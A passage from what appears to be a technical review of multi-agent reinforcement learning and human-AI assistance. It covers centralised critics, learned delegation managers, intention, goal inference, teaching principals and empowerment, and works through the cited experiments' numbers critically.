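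Lyu and colleagues proved that centralised and decentralised critics change the agents' policies in the same way on average, once the critics have learned the correct values. This is because the decentralised critic's value is the centralised critic's value averaged over what the other agents might have seen and done. Lyu and colleagues also proved that updates from a centralised critic vary at least as much as those from a decentralised one. Before this work, researchers had widely assumed that a centralised critic makes agents more cooperative and training more stable.

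In the breakfast game, for example, if the partner picks milk half the time, a centralised critic values cereal at 3 in some rounds and 0 in others, depending on the drink, while a decentralised critic values it at 1.5 every time. The agent choosing the food can't see the drink in advance, so the centralised critic's extra detail only makes the agent's updates less steady.

In the Climb Game, the centralised critic learned that both agents choosing A is worth 11, but this didn't help the separate policies. Training still evaluated agent 1's choice of A by what agent 2 happened to do, and agent 2 seldom chose A. A single controller that picked both actions together always found the best outcome.

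Results on grids were similar. In Move Box, two agents have to push a heavy box together to one of two destinations, worth 10 and 100 points. Agents with either kind of critic went for the nearer destination, worth 10. In Capture Target, where agents have to catch a moving target at the same moment, the centralised critic did worse relative to the decentralised one as the grid grew from 4×4 to 12×12. The two kinds of critic performed about equally in many of the other tasks.

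The proofs assume that the critics have finished learning, which in practice they haven't. Lyu and colleagues expect a centralised critic to learn its values more reliably, because it doesn't have to average over actions it can't see. They conclude that a centralised critic gives less biased values but noisier updates.

### When the best joint action is untested

More recent evidence points the same way, with one exception. In *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, Atif, Atif and colleagues (2026) had two predators chase two prey on small grids. They compared independent Q-learning, in which each agent keeps values for its own five actions, with central Q-learning, in which each team keeps one table for all 25 combinations of its two members' actions. They used tables instead of neural networks so that any difference would come from the learning method. They also varied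 the agents' speed and stamina, for six settings in all.

Central Q-learning did worse in both roles. Its predators took up to 18.2 steps longer to capture prey, and its prey were caught up to 24.4 steps sooner. The differences were statistically significant in 22 of 24 comparisons on the 5×5 grid and in all 24 on the 8×8 grid.

Part of the explanation may be how the agents used the table. Each agent averaged the values over its partner's five actions, as if the partner chose at random, and took the action with the best average. In the Climb Game, this rule would lead both agents to choose C even if they knew the whole payoff table. Atif and colleagues therefore tested a version in which both predators carry out the best joint action in the table:

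| | 5×5 grid | 8×8 grid |
|---|---|---|
| Possible arrangements of the four agents | about 280,000 | about 11.3 million |
| Arrangements visited in training | nearly all | about half |
| Visits in which the team had never tried its top-rated joint action | 14–27% | 80–94% |
| Effect of carrying out the best joint action | 42% faster capture in one setting, little or no help elsewhere | 6–15% slower capture in every setting |

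The only large gain came with faster prey and unlimited stamina, where the average capture time fell from 40.8 steps to 23.7. On the larger grid, the joint action with the highest estimated value was usually one the team had never tried. All values start at zero and most rewards are negative, so an untried action stays at zero and looks better than those the team has tried. Atif and colleagues think this probably explains the different results on the two grids, but they did not test it directly.

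They also found that how a program chooses between actions of equal value could decide which method seemed better. Programs for independent Q-learning usually take the first such action in the list, whereas their program for central Q-learning picked one at random. With this difference, when both teams used the same method on the 8×8 grid, captures came sooner with independent learning in five of six settings. When both methods broke ties at random, captures came sooner with central learning in five of six. Even the second result doesn't show that central learning produces better hunters, because a short chase can also mean that the prey are bad at escaping.

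In this study, one predator can catch a prey alone, so the task never requires teamwork, which is a major limitation for questions about cooperation. The successful version also depended on both predators seeing the same state and looking up the same joint action. An assistant that doesn't know which fruit counts can't look up the best joint action, because that action depends on the fruit. In that setting, central training can help assign credit, as it does in the dueling learner, but the assistant still has to infer the goal from what it has seen.

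### What the final score hides

Woodward and colleagues could see the three phases in the one-dimensional game because they recorded each agent's contribution separately. The joint reward alone would not have shown that the principal started doing the work and then stopped.

*Coordination Matters* (Cardei, Landers and Doryab, 2026) measures how much a team's total can hide. In its test environment, agents choose tasks spread over a grid, travel to them and carry them out. If several agents choose the same task at once, the nearest keeps it and the others lose a step. The paper counts conflicts (tasks that more than one agent chose) and forced idling (agents that lost a step as a result). If three agents choose the same task, they create one conflict and two idle agents.

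They made 276 comparisons between pairs of learning methods across nine versions of the environment. In 121 of these, the two methods' average returns differed by no more than 1 per cent. Yet in 31 of the 121, one method had at least twice as many conflicts as the other, and in 38, one method had at least twice as much forced idling. These ratios may exaggerate the practical difference where both counts are small, because losing one step matters little in a journey of dozens.

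Adding a penalty for conflicts made them less frequent but hardly affected how well the agents did the task. In a version with five agents and 12 tasks, the conflict rate fell by 22.4, 11.7 and 3.8 per cent for three methods. Their task returns, not counting the penalty, changed by less than 0.4 per cent, so looking only at the return would have missed the penalty's effect.

In Level-Based Foraging, where agents have to combine their levels to lift food, methods with similar scores also behaved differently. With two agents that saw the whole grid, MAPPO, which trains with a centralised critic, scored 0.984 and independent Q-learning scored 0.994. But the independent Q-learners made 65 per cent fewer failed attempts to lift food and collected it 16 per cent faster.

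However, a low number of conflicts is not always a good sign. In a simulated warehouse with four robots, only 0.16 per cent of movements under MAPPO were cancelled because robots were in each other's way, compared with 2.27 per cent under IPPO, its counterpart without a centralised critic. But the MAPPO robots had fewer conflicts because they did so little, making only 0.12 deliveries per episode compared with 2.7 for the IPPO robots.

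Measures of teamwork can mislead too. On the small grid, Atif and colleagues found that trained predators caught prey together more often than random predators did in 20 of 24 combinations of method and setting. Joint catches don't necessarily show cooperation, because two predators that each chase the nearest prey would also end up in the same place. In 21 of the 24 combinations, the trained predators were less likely than random ones to approach from opposite sides, which would have cut off the prey's escape.

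To separate teamwork from individual skill, Atif and colleagues replaced each predator in turn with one that moved at random. If $C$ is the number of captures per step, 1 and 2 are the trained predators and $R$ is a random one, the gain from hunting together is

$$(C_{12} - C_{RR}) - (C_{1R} - C_{RR}) - (C_{R2} - C_{RR})$$

This gain is zero if the predators' contributions simply add up, as the dueling learner assumes for single actions. It was clearly positive in only two of the 24 combinations, and in both it disappeared when the predators always took their best move instead of moving at random 10 per cent of the time.

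## When does the principal leave the work to others?

By the end of training in the one-dimensional game, the assistant does nearly all the collecting. The principal has no action for handing over a task, so an observer can infer delegation only from what the principal stops doing. Other designs make delegation an explicit action, usually by adding a manager that chooses which agent moves next. An observer can then see delegation directly, and the important question is whether the manager picks the right agent.

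### Is an idle principal delegating on purpose?

Woodward and colleagues called the principal's delegation in the one-dimensional game "explicit and intentional" because the principal hardly moved late in an episode, contributed little of the total reward, and, even when next to a good object, waited for the assistant to cross the grid and collect it.

The movement penalty alone could produce all of this. It applies only to the principal, so if the assistant is sure to fetch a good object, waiting earns 1 point and collecting the object earns 0.9. Objects stay long enough for the assistant to reach them from anywhere on the row, so the best joint policy is for the principal to stand still, regardless of what its network represents about the assistant.

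Discounting makes the choice closer. Woodward and colleagues trained the agents with a discount factor of 0.95. If the principal needs one move and the assistant needs $d$, waiting is better only if

$$0.95^{\,d-1} > 0.9$$

This holds when the assistant is two or three moves away, but at four moves its pickup is worth only 0.86. A principal that waits for an assistant at the far end of the row therefore scores about 0.04 points less than one that collects the object itself, a loss so small that imperfect training could easily explain it.

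Results from the five-by-five grid also favour the simpler explanation. When Woodward and colleagues told the assistant the target, the principal had nothing to teach, yet it left all the collecting to the assistant only when its own moves were penalised. The comparison with the row isn't exact. If the principal stays idle on the larger grid, some objects remain uncollected when time runs out, but on the row a new object appears only every five steps, so one collector can nearly keep up. Training the agents on the row without a penalty would be a more direct test.

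### What "intentional" could mean

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that experiments can test. An agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would be just as good, provided it were guaranteed to produce the same outcome. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would leave the garage alone if he were sure to get the money anyway, so he intends to get the money. Guaranteeing the destruction of the car would not change his mind, so its destruction is a side effect. When an agent has several reasons, the definition uses the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make the other action just as good.

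Suppose the principal waits next to a good object that the assistant will fetch. Ignoring discounting, waiting earns 1 point, and stepping onto the object earns 0.9 because the step carries a 0.1 penalty. If the designer guaranteed that the assistant would get the object even when the principal stepped towards it, the step would still incur the penalty. If the designer removed the penalty, stepping would earn 1 point, the same as waiting. By this definition, the principal intends to avoid the penalty, and the assistant's pickup is a side effect.

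The principal makes its first trip to a good object in order to inform the assistant. If it stayed put, the assistant would conclude that the other class was good and start collecting the wrong objects. If staying put were guaranteed to tell the assistant the right class, the assistant could collect even the first object without a penalty, and the principal would have no reason to move. The word "intentional" therefore fits the principal's teaching better than its waiting.

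Both arguments assume that the principal responds to how its actions affect the reward. Ward and colleagues show that an observer can recover an agent's intentions from its behaviour if the agent adapts optimally to relevant changes in its environment. A network trained on one version of a game may not adapt to another, so an experimenter would have to include the changes in training or retrain the agents after each change.

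### Two tests

The principal occasionally communicated again after the assistant had behaved poorly, which may support Woodward and colleagues' interpretation. They take this as a sign that the principal was monitoring the assistant, but they don't say how often it happened or whether the principal ever took the work back.

Training with an unreliable assistant would test whether the principal's waiting depends on what the assistant does. In half the training episodes, the assistant could stop collecting partway through without warning. A principal that tracks the assistant should wait at first and start collecting after the assistant misses a good object it could have reached, whereas one that has only learned to stand still after the first object would stay idle. Introducing the unreliable assistant only after training would be quicker, but the results would be harder to interpret because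 a principal that has rarely encountered a failure may not have learned how to respond to one.

Penalizing both agents equally would test whether the principal waits because only it is penalized. The agent nearer to an object could then collect it with less penalty, so after retraining the principal should go back to collecting nearby objects. If it still waited, the difference in penalties could not be the whole explanation.

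The version in which the assistant knows the target resembles a third test, which would check whether the principal moves in order to teach. In experiment 1B, the principal's own score fell to zero in that version, possibly because it no longer needed to teach the assistant. But the principal also has less reason to collect objects when the assistant knows the target, so its score could have fallen even if it had never been teaching. Placing a few objects where only the principal can reach them would help separate the two explanations.

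### Managers that choose who moves

Explicit delegation has a longer history in hierarchical reinforcement learning, where one policy sets goals and another carries them out. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes a version called feudal reinforcement learning, in which a manager sets abstract goals for a worker and learns which goals bring reward in the long run, without needing to master the individual moves. The paper also notes that hierarchical methods lack explicit ways to handle a lower-level policy that fails.

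Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2022), in *A Cognitive Framework for Delegation Between Error-Prone AI and Human Agents*, built a manager for agents that make mistakes. The team shares one cell of a 10-by-15 grid with walls and has to get from a start cell to a goal cell. At each step, the manager picks one of two agents to choose the team's next move. One stands for an AI system and uses Q-learning. The other is a simulated human (no people took part) and uses instance-based learning, which values an action by its remembered outcomes and gives more weight to recent and frequent ones.

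Once the navigating agents had learned to reach the goal, Fuchs and colleagues added error cells, some affecting only the first agent, some only the second, and some both. An agent in a cell that affects it has a fixed probability of stepping off the shortest route. The manager sees the team's position but not the agents' moves or error rates. At the end of each game, it receives 100 if the team has reached the goal and −100 if not, minus the number of steps in either case. It has 20,000 games to learn from these totals which agent to choose in each cell.

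The manager learned the difference between the agents better when it was clearer. When both had an error rate of 25 per cent, the manager usually, but not always, chose the agent that could not err in the current cell. The wrong choice still does no harm three times out of four, so a single game gives little evidence that the choice was wrong. With error rates of 25 and 75 per cent, the manager almost always picked the more reliable agent in cells where both could err.

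In the last setting, the first agent always erred in its error cells, and the second agent never erred. The paper reports little preference between them in the shared error cells, which is odd because choosing the second agent there avoids every error. Fuchs and colleagues had predicted indifference in the cells that were error cells only for the second agent, where neither agent can err in this setting, so the paper probably names the wrong kind of cell.

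At best, the managed team improved on the error-prone agents by about 80 per cent, and the trained manager did 38 per cent better than one that chose at random. These gains came from combining agents that could already navigate. The manager can't move, so it never chooses between doing the work and leaving it to another agent. The navigating agents' policies also stay fixed, so the manager doesn't have to adapt to partners that keep changing.

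*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) proposes a setting for repeated decisions in which the principal meets a new environment each time and chooses whether to act or delegate to another agent. The principal follows a rule that favours options with high average results so far, while also trying less familiar ones. In preliminary simulations, its choices converged towards the best delegation policy. The paper warns that learning by trial and error becomes less suitable as the stakes rise, because the principal has to try the worse option to find out that it is worse.

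### Agents with different speeds and prices

In *Optimizing Delegation Between Human and AI Collaborative Agents* (Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, 2023), the navigating agents also differ in whether they move one, two or three cells at a time. A longer move may include turns, and the manager can't intervene until the chosen agent's move is over. A fast agent covers more ground on an open stretch, but an error can take it further off course. Hitting a wall ends the move early and reduces the manager's reward by 10.

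The manager also pays a price for each use of an agent. In one version, the prices are 1, 4 and 7 for agents that move one, two and three cells, and in the other they are 7, 4 and 1. Every step short of the goal costs a further point, and reaching the goal earns 100. On a clear six-cell path to the goal, without errors or discounting, each agent would earn the manager the following reward:

| Agent | Uses needed | Reward with prices 1, 4, 7 | Reward with prices 7, 4, 1 |
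|---|---|---|---|
| One cell per move | 6 | 89 | 53 |
| Two cells per move | 3 | 86 | 86 |
| Three cells per move | 2 | 85 | 97 |

When the penalty for speed is high, the three agents perform nearly equally well on a clear path, so the manager's choice should depend on walls and errors. When the penalty is low, the fastest agent has a 44-point advantage over the slowest, enough to offset several collisions.

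Trained managers outperformed random ones under both sets of prices, and did best when at least one agent made few errors. The plots by Fuchs and colleagues don't include a manager that always chooses the better agent. Such a manager could also beat random choice, so the results don't show how much the team gains from switching between agents. The paper proves that Q-learning converges for a manager that chooses between agents, under the usual conditions. The proof treats each navigating agent's policy as fixed, so it doesn't cover an assistant that is still learning.

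### When handovers carry a penalty

If switching carries no penalty, a manager has a reason to switch whenever another agent is even slightly better in the next cell. Suppose an agent errs in one cell with probability 0.25, and an error wastes two steps, one off the route and one back. Handing over to an agent that never errs in that cell saves half a step on average. If the manager then has to switch back, there are two handovers, so switching is worthwhile only if the penalty for each is less than a quarter of a step.

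Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2024), in *Optimizing Delegation in Collaborative Human-AI Hybrid Teams*, argue that frequent transfers of control could hinder a team, so their manager intervenes only when the team breaks a constraint, such as a minimum distance to another vehicle. The manager then gives control to one agent, possibly the same one as before, until the next violation. In simulated driving, some managed teams reached about 187 per cent of the best single agent's performance.

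A companion paper brings the design back to grids. In *Optimizing Risk-averse Human-AI Hybrid Teams* (Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, 2024), some cells end the episode in failure. The navigating agents have learned to keep different distances from these cells, and the manager intervenes whenever the team comes within a set distance of one. After $\rho$ interventions, the manager's reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 - \tanh(\nu\rho) & \text{if the team reaches the goal} \\ -\tanh(\nu\rho) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

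where $\nu$ sets the size of the penalty. With $\nu = 0.1$, for example, reaching the goal is worth 0.90 after one intervention and 0.54 after five. The penalty applies to every intervention, whether or not control changes hands.

Fuchs and colleagues scored the teams by adding the number of interventions to the length of the path, so lower is better. The scores below are averages for teams of two:

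| Grid | Team | Distance 0 | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Distance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle Cliff | One agent ignores proximity | 8.0 | 9.50–9.55 | 13.14–13.39 | 15.0 |
| Angle Cliff | Both agents cautious | 8.0 | 8.0 | 12.0 | 15.0 |
| Angle Cliff | Best possible | 8.0 | 8.0 | 12.0 | 15.0 |
| Maze | One agent ignores proximity | 14.9–15.2 | 15.4–15.5 | 18.5–18.9 | 21.0–21.8 |
| Maze | Both agents cautious | 17.0 | 17.0 | 19.0 | 23.0 |
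| Maze | Best possible | 14.0 | 15.0 | 18.0 | 21.0 |

In a third grid, Hallways, every team matched the best possible score except at distance 3, where they averaged 24.5 against 24.0.

Including an agent that ignores proximity helped teams in the Maze but hurt them in Angle Cliff. The shortest route through the Maze passes close to a failure cell, and cautious agents take a longer one, so a manager with two cautious agents cannot use the shortest route. In Angle Cliff, cautious pairs matched the best possible score at every distance. A manager with only one cautious agent could probably have done the same by always choosing it, but at distances 1 and 2 its team averaged more than a point worse.

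The manager's reward also differs from the score because it has no term for path length. This may be why the mixed teams in the Maze averaged about 15 at distance 0, where they could probably have taken the 14-step route without any intervention.

Most teams came close to the best possible scores, but Fuchs and colleagues did not train a manager without the penalty, so their results don't show how many interventions it prevented. *Learning to Switch Among Agents in a Team* (2020) made that kind of comparison in a simulated lane-driving task with a human and a machine driver, varying the penalties for switching drivers and for human control. The learned policy relied on the machine in light traffic and handed control to the human as traffic grew. Removing both penalties made it switch to the human more often in heavy traffic.

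### Delegation between agents, with and without a history

A central manager isn't the only way to make delegation explicit. Lu, Mudireddy and colleagues (2026), in *History Matters*, let each agent choose between doing a task, passing it on and doing nothing. An agent that executes a task pays an execution cost, and one that passes it on pays a smaller delegation cost. Agent $i$'s reward for a step is

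$$R_i = \alpha \bar{R} - \beta C_i$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the reward from the task, $C_i$ is the agent's own cost, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ put the two on the same scale. The group maximises the sum of its members' rewards. Passing a task to a weaker agent therefore makes sense when the saving in execution cost outweighs the delegation cost and any loss in quality.

Lu and colleagues add that an agent's willingness to take on a costly task may depend on how others have behaved, and they illustrate this with a game of two steps:

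1. Agent A either does nothing or helps agent B, which costs A 0.1 points and gives B 1 point.
2. Agent B either gives A 9 points or gives it nothing. B's own reward at this step is 0 or 10 with equal probability, whatever either agent does.

If B gives A the 9 points only when A has helped, A's best choice is to help. A then earns $-0.1 + 9 = 8.9$ and B earns $1 + 5 = 6.0$ on average. Without access to the history, B can't make its choice depend on A's, so A has no reason to help. In the best equilibrium, B then gives A the 9 points unconditionally, so A earns 9.0 and B earns 5.0.

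History therefore raises the total reward from 14.0 to 14.9. B gains 1 point from A's help, and A loses 0.1 by giving it. The paper's main comparison is with a poorer equilibrium without history, in which B gives nothing and the rewards are 0 and 5.0. The total with history is 9.9 points higher than in that equilibrium, but 9 of those points come from B's giving, which is also possible without history.

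The example depends on B being exactly indifferent to giving A the 9 points at the second step. If B lost even a little by giving them, it would withhold them, because the game ends there and it has nothing more to gain. A would foresee this and not help. Neither agent passes a task to the other, so the example is about returning favours. It bears on delegation only if agents accept tasks for the same reason they return favours.

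The experiments in *History Matters* mainly use school maths questions and three language models of different strength and price, and none uses a grid. In one of the main experiments, a central network learned to decide whether the strongest model should answer a question itself or pass it down a chain to a cheaper one. Each handover added 5 per cent of the answering model's cost. Compared with always using the strongest model, the average return per episode of 32 questions rose from 23.9 to 27.6, accuracy rose from 97.1 to 98.2 per cent, and the cost fell from 6.3 to 3.3 cents.

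Lu and colleagues count each cent as 1 point, so about 3.0 of the 3.7 points gained are savings. Similarly, most of the gain in the one-dimensional game came from the principal avoiding movement penalties. The design may partly explain the rise in accuracy. Each question allowed three attempts, but the models' answers were fixed in advance, so a second attempt could succeed only with a different model.

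In another experiment, any model could pass a question to any other, and several could answer at once. This system had a lower average return than the chain on the same questions, 25.2 against 28.7. It had 189 combinations of actions to explore instead of three, and it often paid for several answers to one question. A further experiment, in which two agents take turns helping each other and can pay for help, has no grid either.

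### How much did the principal delegate?

Researchers have several ways to measure delegation, and they can disagree:

| Measure | Example | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's share of the reward | 28% with free movement, 89% with a penalty of 0.4 on the principal | Changes with the penalty, and exceeds 100% if the principal's own score is negative |
| Assistant's share of the moves | An assistant without memory moved on 80% of steps but collected nothing | Counts wandering as work |
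| Number of handovers | A random manager of two agents changes agent on half the steps | Says nothing about whether a change helps, and needs an explicit handover to count |
| Loss when the assistant is removed | 0.6 points with free movement, 2.4 with the penalty | Depends on whether the principal can retrain |

The share of the reward shows who earned the points, but not whether the principal could have earned them itself. In Experiment 3, the assistant's share was 125 per cent because the principal's own score was negative, yet the assistant often needed the principal's answer to earn anything.

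Removing the assistant comes closer to measuring what the principal gains by delegating. The losses in the table compare a trained pair with a principal that learned to work alone. Taking the assistant away from a trained pair would instead test whether the principal can resume the work itself. In the one-dimensional game, a principal that learned alone scores 5.99. If the principal from a trained pair kept behaving as it does with its assistant, it would collect the first object half the time and then stand still. It would score about 0.1, earning half a point from objects and losing 0.4 in movement penalties.

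## Must the assistant know what the principal wants?

In the shape game, an assistant that doesn't know the target can't help. Other kinds of help depend less on the goal. For example, unlocking a door makes it easier for the principal to reach anything on the other side. Researchers have therefore tried both goal inference, in which the assistant estimates what the principal wants from the principal's actions, and help that doesn't require knowing the goal, in which the assistant tries to give the principal more control over where it can go. With goal inference, the assistant may help towards the wrong goal. The second approach avoids that mistake, but on some grids it leaves a third agent worse off.

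### How sure must the assistant be?

Suppose the principal wants to reach either A or B, on opposite sides of a grid. At each step it moves towards its true goal with probability 0.8 and towards the other with probability 0.2. If the assistant believes with probability $p$ that the goal is A and then sees a step towards A, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$p' = \frac{0.8\,p}{0.8\,p + 0.2\,(1-p)}$$

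An assistant that starts at 0.5 moves to 0.8 after one such step and to 0.94 after two.

When to start helping depends on what a mistake costs. If correct help gains 2 points and wrong help loses 10, helping towards A is worth

$$2p - 10(1-p) = 12p - 10$$

on average. This is positive only when $p$ is above 0.83. After one step, help would lose 0.4 points on average, so the assistant should wait. After two, it would gain 1.29.

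Even above the threshold, the assistant can do better by watching a little longer. If it waits for a third step and helps only if that step also points to A, it earns 1.39 points on average, because it avoids some of the mistakes that lose points. It should therefore help after two steps only if waiting one more step would lower its score by more than about 0.09 points.

The calculation also depends on the assistant modelling the principal correctly. If the principal steps towards its goal only 60 per cent of the time, the probability that A is the goal after two steps towards it is just 0.69. An assistant that assumed 80 per cent would help anyway and lose 1.7 points on average. Some steps carry no information, such as those where a wall leaves the principal only one way to go.

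### A principal that teaches

The principal can make its goal easier to infer by acting differently than it would alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on a grid where the reward is concentrated around certain points. The assistant knows where these points are but not how much each is worth, which can be a negative amount. For the first half of the episode, the principal steers a robot while the assistant watches. The assistant then takes control of the robot, starting from a random cell.

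A principal that simply acts well goes straight to the best spot and stays there. The assistant learns where that spot is but little about the rest of the grid. In the example that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show, a principal that teaches visits both areas of high reward. It chooses its path $\tau$ to maximise

$$\phi(\tau)^{\top}\theta - \eta\,\lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau) \rVert^2$$

The first term is the reward collected along the path. In the second, $\phi(\tau)$ measures how much time the path spends near each point, and $\phi_\theta$ is the average the assistant would expect from a principal with values $\theta$. The number $\eta$ sets how much reward the principal will give up to match that expectation.

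For example, suppose two spots are worth 1 and 0.8 points per step, and the assistant would expect the principal to spend six steps at the better spot and four at the other. Ignoring travel, spending all ten steps at the better spot earns 10 points, but the squared mismatch is $4^2 + 4^2 = 32$. A six–four split earns 9.2 points with no mismatch. The principal should therefore split its time if $32\eta > 0.8$, which requires a weight on teaching, $\eta$, of only slightly more than 0.025.

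Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the two principals on 500 randomly drawn sets of values. After watching the teaching principal, the assistant made estimates that were closer to the truth and lost less reward through errors in them. Both principals were programs, so the experiment shows that teaching would help this assistant, but not that people would teach this way.

The assistant learned most when it expected the principal to make some mistakes. If it expected random behaviour, it learned nothing from the path. If it expected perfect behaviour, many sets of values led to the same best path, so the principal had no way to show which was right.

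In this experiment only the principal adapts, and the assistant interprets every path as an ordinary attempt to earn reward. Planning the best behaviour for both at once is harder, because it requires choosing an action for the principal under every possible goal. Five actions and ten goals give $5^{10}$, or nearly ten million, combinations at each step. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this exponential growth by exploiting the principal's lack of uncertainty. In the larger games they could then solve, the principal taught and the assistant interpreted its actions as teaching, which earned the principal more reward.

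### When the assistant expects to be taught

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* uses a small example with building blocks instead of a grid to show why the assistant's interpretation matters. Two blocks are already stacked. The principal adds a third and the assistant adds a fourth, and each can go on top of the stack or beside it. The principal wants either a low shape, with both new blocks beside the stack, or a tall shape, with one on top and one beside. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong block loses 1.

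A literal assistant assumes that the principal acts as it would alone. Alone, a principal that wants the low shape always places its block beside the stack, while one that wants the tall shape can start with either block and does each half the time. If the assistant's initial belief in the low shape is $b$, then after seeing a block placed beside the stack its belief is

$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

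With $b = 0.25$, this is only 0.4, so the assistant puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. If the principal puts its block on top instead, the assistant becomes certain that the principal wants the tall shape and completes it. Whenever $b$ is below one third, a principal that wants the low shape cannot get it, however reliably it acts. The paper calls such an assistant incorrigible, meaning that the principal can't correct its course.

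An assistant that expects to be taught considers what a principal would do to make its goal clear. A principal that wants the tall shape can place its block on top of the stack, which is unambiguous and doesn't reduce the team's reward. If the principal places its block beside the stack instead, it must want the low shape, whatever the assistant believed before. The paper proves that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible joint behaviour in games where the reasoning assigns each goal its own actions and signalling never reduces the team's reward.

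The proof assumes that the principal does in fact teach. With $b = 0.25$ as the true frequency of the low shape, the average rewards in the example are:

| | Principal acts as it would alone | Principal teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Literal assistant | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Assistant that expects teaching | 1.25 | 2.0 |

When the principal isn't teaching, an assistant that expects it to teach does worse than the literal one. Half the time, a principal that wants the tall shape places its block beside the stack, and the assistant mistakes this for a signal. The paper acknowledges that earlier work raised this kind of doubt, but argues that people still have more control over an assistant that responds strongly to what they do. In the example, a principal that learns how the assistant interprets its moves can at least get either shape.

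People may have little reason to teach in this case, so it is less clear whether they would. The argument starts with a principal that imagines a literal assistant which sometimes makes mistakes. If the principal wants the tall shape, placing the first block on top is better only because this imagined assistant might respond wrongly to a block beside the stack. The advantage is 0.56 points if the imagined assistant then chooses correctly 60 per cent of the time, and 0.04 points if it chooses correctly 98 per cent of the time. A perfectly rational principal would still act on the smaller difference, but a person might not notice it. The paper tests its method only by computation.

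### Learning from different mazes

The assistant can also create situations in which the principal's choices are informative. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2021) built Maze-Maker, a seven-by-seven grid in which two agents control one cart. The doors between cells are locked. At each step, the assistant unlocks two of the four doors around the cart, and the principal tries to move the cart through one. Three rewards, worth 1, 2 and 3 points, lie on the grid and disappear once collected. Only the principal knows where they are, and the assistant never sees the score.

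Before each episode, the assistant commits to which doors it will unlock in each situation, and the principal is told. In effect, the assistant designs a maze and the principal plans the best route through it. If the maze offers only one route, the assistant can learn nothing about the rewards from the principal's path. If it offers two, the principal's choice rules out every arrangement of rewards under which the other route would have been better.

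In the version with an error-free principal, the assistant learns as follows:

1. It picks an arrangement of rewards that is consistent with everything the principal has done so far.
2. It designs the maze that would be best if this arrangement were correct.
3. It observes the principal's full plan for that maze.
4. It rules out the arrangements that would have made a different plan better, and starts again.

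In this procedure, the assistant tries to help using its current guess, without a separate exploration phase. If the guess is wrong, the principal's response may show it. Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that the average loss per episode falls to zero under certain conditions. The main condition is that the principal's behaviour can expose any wrong guess that leads to a poor maze.

After a few episodes, this assistant lost much less reward than one that had seen the principal's plan for only one random maze. New mazes also helped when the principal made mistakes and the assistant saw only the path the principal took. More runs through the same maze improved the assistant's estimate, but the same number of runs through different mazes improved it much more.

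Kleine Büning and colleagues also prove that a single well-chosen environment can be enough to identify the rewards, up to a change of scale or a constant added to all of them. For this, the assistant must be able to make the principal's actions lead anywhere with any probability, which is far more power than the ability to unlock two doors. Maze-Maker also makes inference easier than in most settings, because the principal knows in advance exactly what the assistant will do.

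### Learning to infer goals without being told them

These methods require listing the possible goals or describing them mathematically, then comparing them with the principal's behaviour. This becomes slow when the assistant has to do it at every step. *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained multimodal language models to infer the principal's goal directly, without ever giving them the true goal.

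Their ten-by-ten grid has up to 20 obstacles and eight coloured objects. The principal, a program, wants to put two particular objects next to each other, so there are 28 possible pairs. At every step, the model sees a picture of the principal's path and proposes two pairs, with probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$ that add up to 1. Its training reward is

$$R = \sum_i q_i \log\left(L_i P_i\right) - \sum_i q_i \log q_i$$

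Here $L_i$ is the likelihood a planning program computes for the observed moves if pair $i$ is the goal, and $P_i$ is the pair's prior probability, which is the same for all pairs on the grid.

The last term, the entropy bonus, rewards the model for not being too certain. In the earlier example, two steps towards A have a likelihood of 0.64 if the goal is A and 0.04 if it is B. Leaving out the prior, which is the same for both goals, the reward is −0.45 if the model puts all its probability on A and −1.14 if it divides it equally. The highest reward, −0.39, comes from putting 94 per cent on A and 6 per cent on B, which is the split given by Bayes' rule. Without the entropy bonus, putting everything on A would give the highest reward.

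The assistant combines the two proposals by weighting the value of each of its actions by their probabilities. It then tries to fetch the object that the principal isn't likely to fetch itself. Zhang and colleagues measured the speedup, which is the time the principal needs with a stationary assistant divided by the time with an active one, minus 1:

| Source of the goal proposals | Speedup (%) |
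|---|---|
| Random goal | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, before training | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, after training | 23.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, before training | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, after training | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.0 |

With a speedup of 24.5 per cent, a 50-step task takes about 40 steps. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash kept changing their predictions, so the assistant kept changing direction and never picked up an object before the task ended.

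The comparison probably overstates the benefit of the training method. Zhang and colleagues told the trained models in the prompt that the principal always fetches the nearer object first, which is useful to an assistant that has to fetch the other one. They also required these models to list the objects in that order, while the untrained models had less constrained prompts. The test used only 20 episodes, each with three random seeds, and the principal had to pause after every move while carrying something, which leaves more time for an assistant to save. They report no result for an assistant that knows the goal, so it is unclear how much better than 24.5 per cent such an assistant could do.

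The model's probabilities also cover only the two pairs in its output. Before the principal has moved, each of the 28 pairs has a probability of about 4 per cent, but the model still has to divide 100 per cent between two of them. An assistant that compared the model's probabilities with a threshold such as 0.83 could therefore act too early.

Considering several goals seems to help. In a separate simulated household, the full method, in which the model proposed up to ten goals, gave a speedup of 19.1 per cent. The speedup was 10.3 per cent when the model proposed only the most likely goal, and 5.2 per cent without the entropy bonus. Zhang and colleagues did not repeat these tests on the grid.

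### Help that needs no goal

An assistant can avoid goal inference by increasing the principal's empowerment, a measure of how much its actions influence its future states. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005, using mutual information, which is the number of bits that knowing an agent's action $A$ reveals about its later state $S$:

$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A)$$

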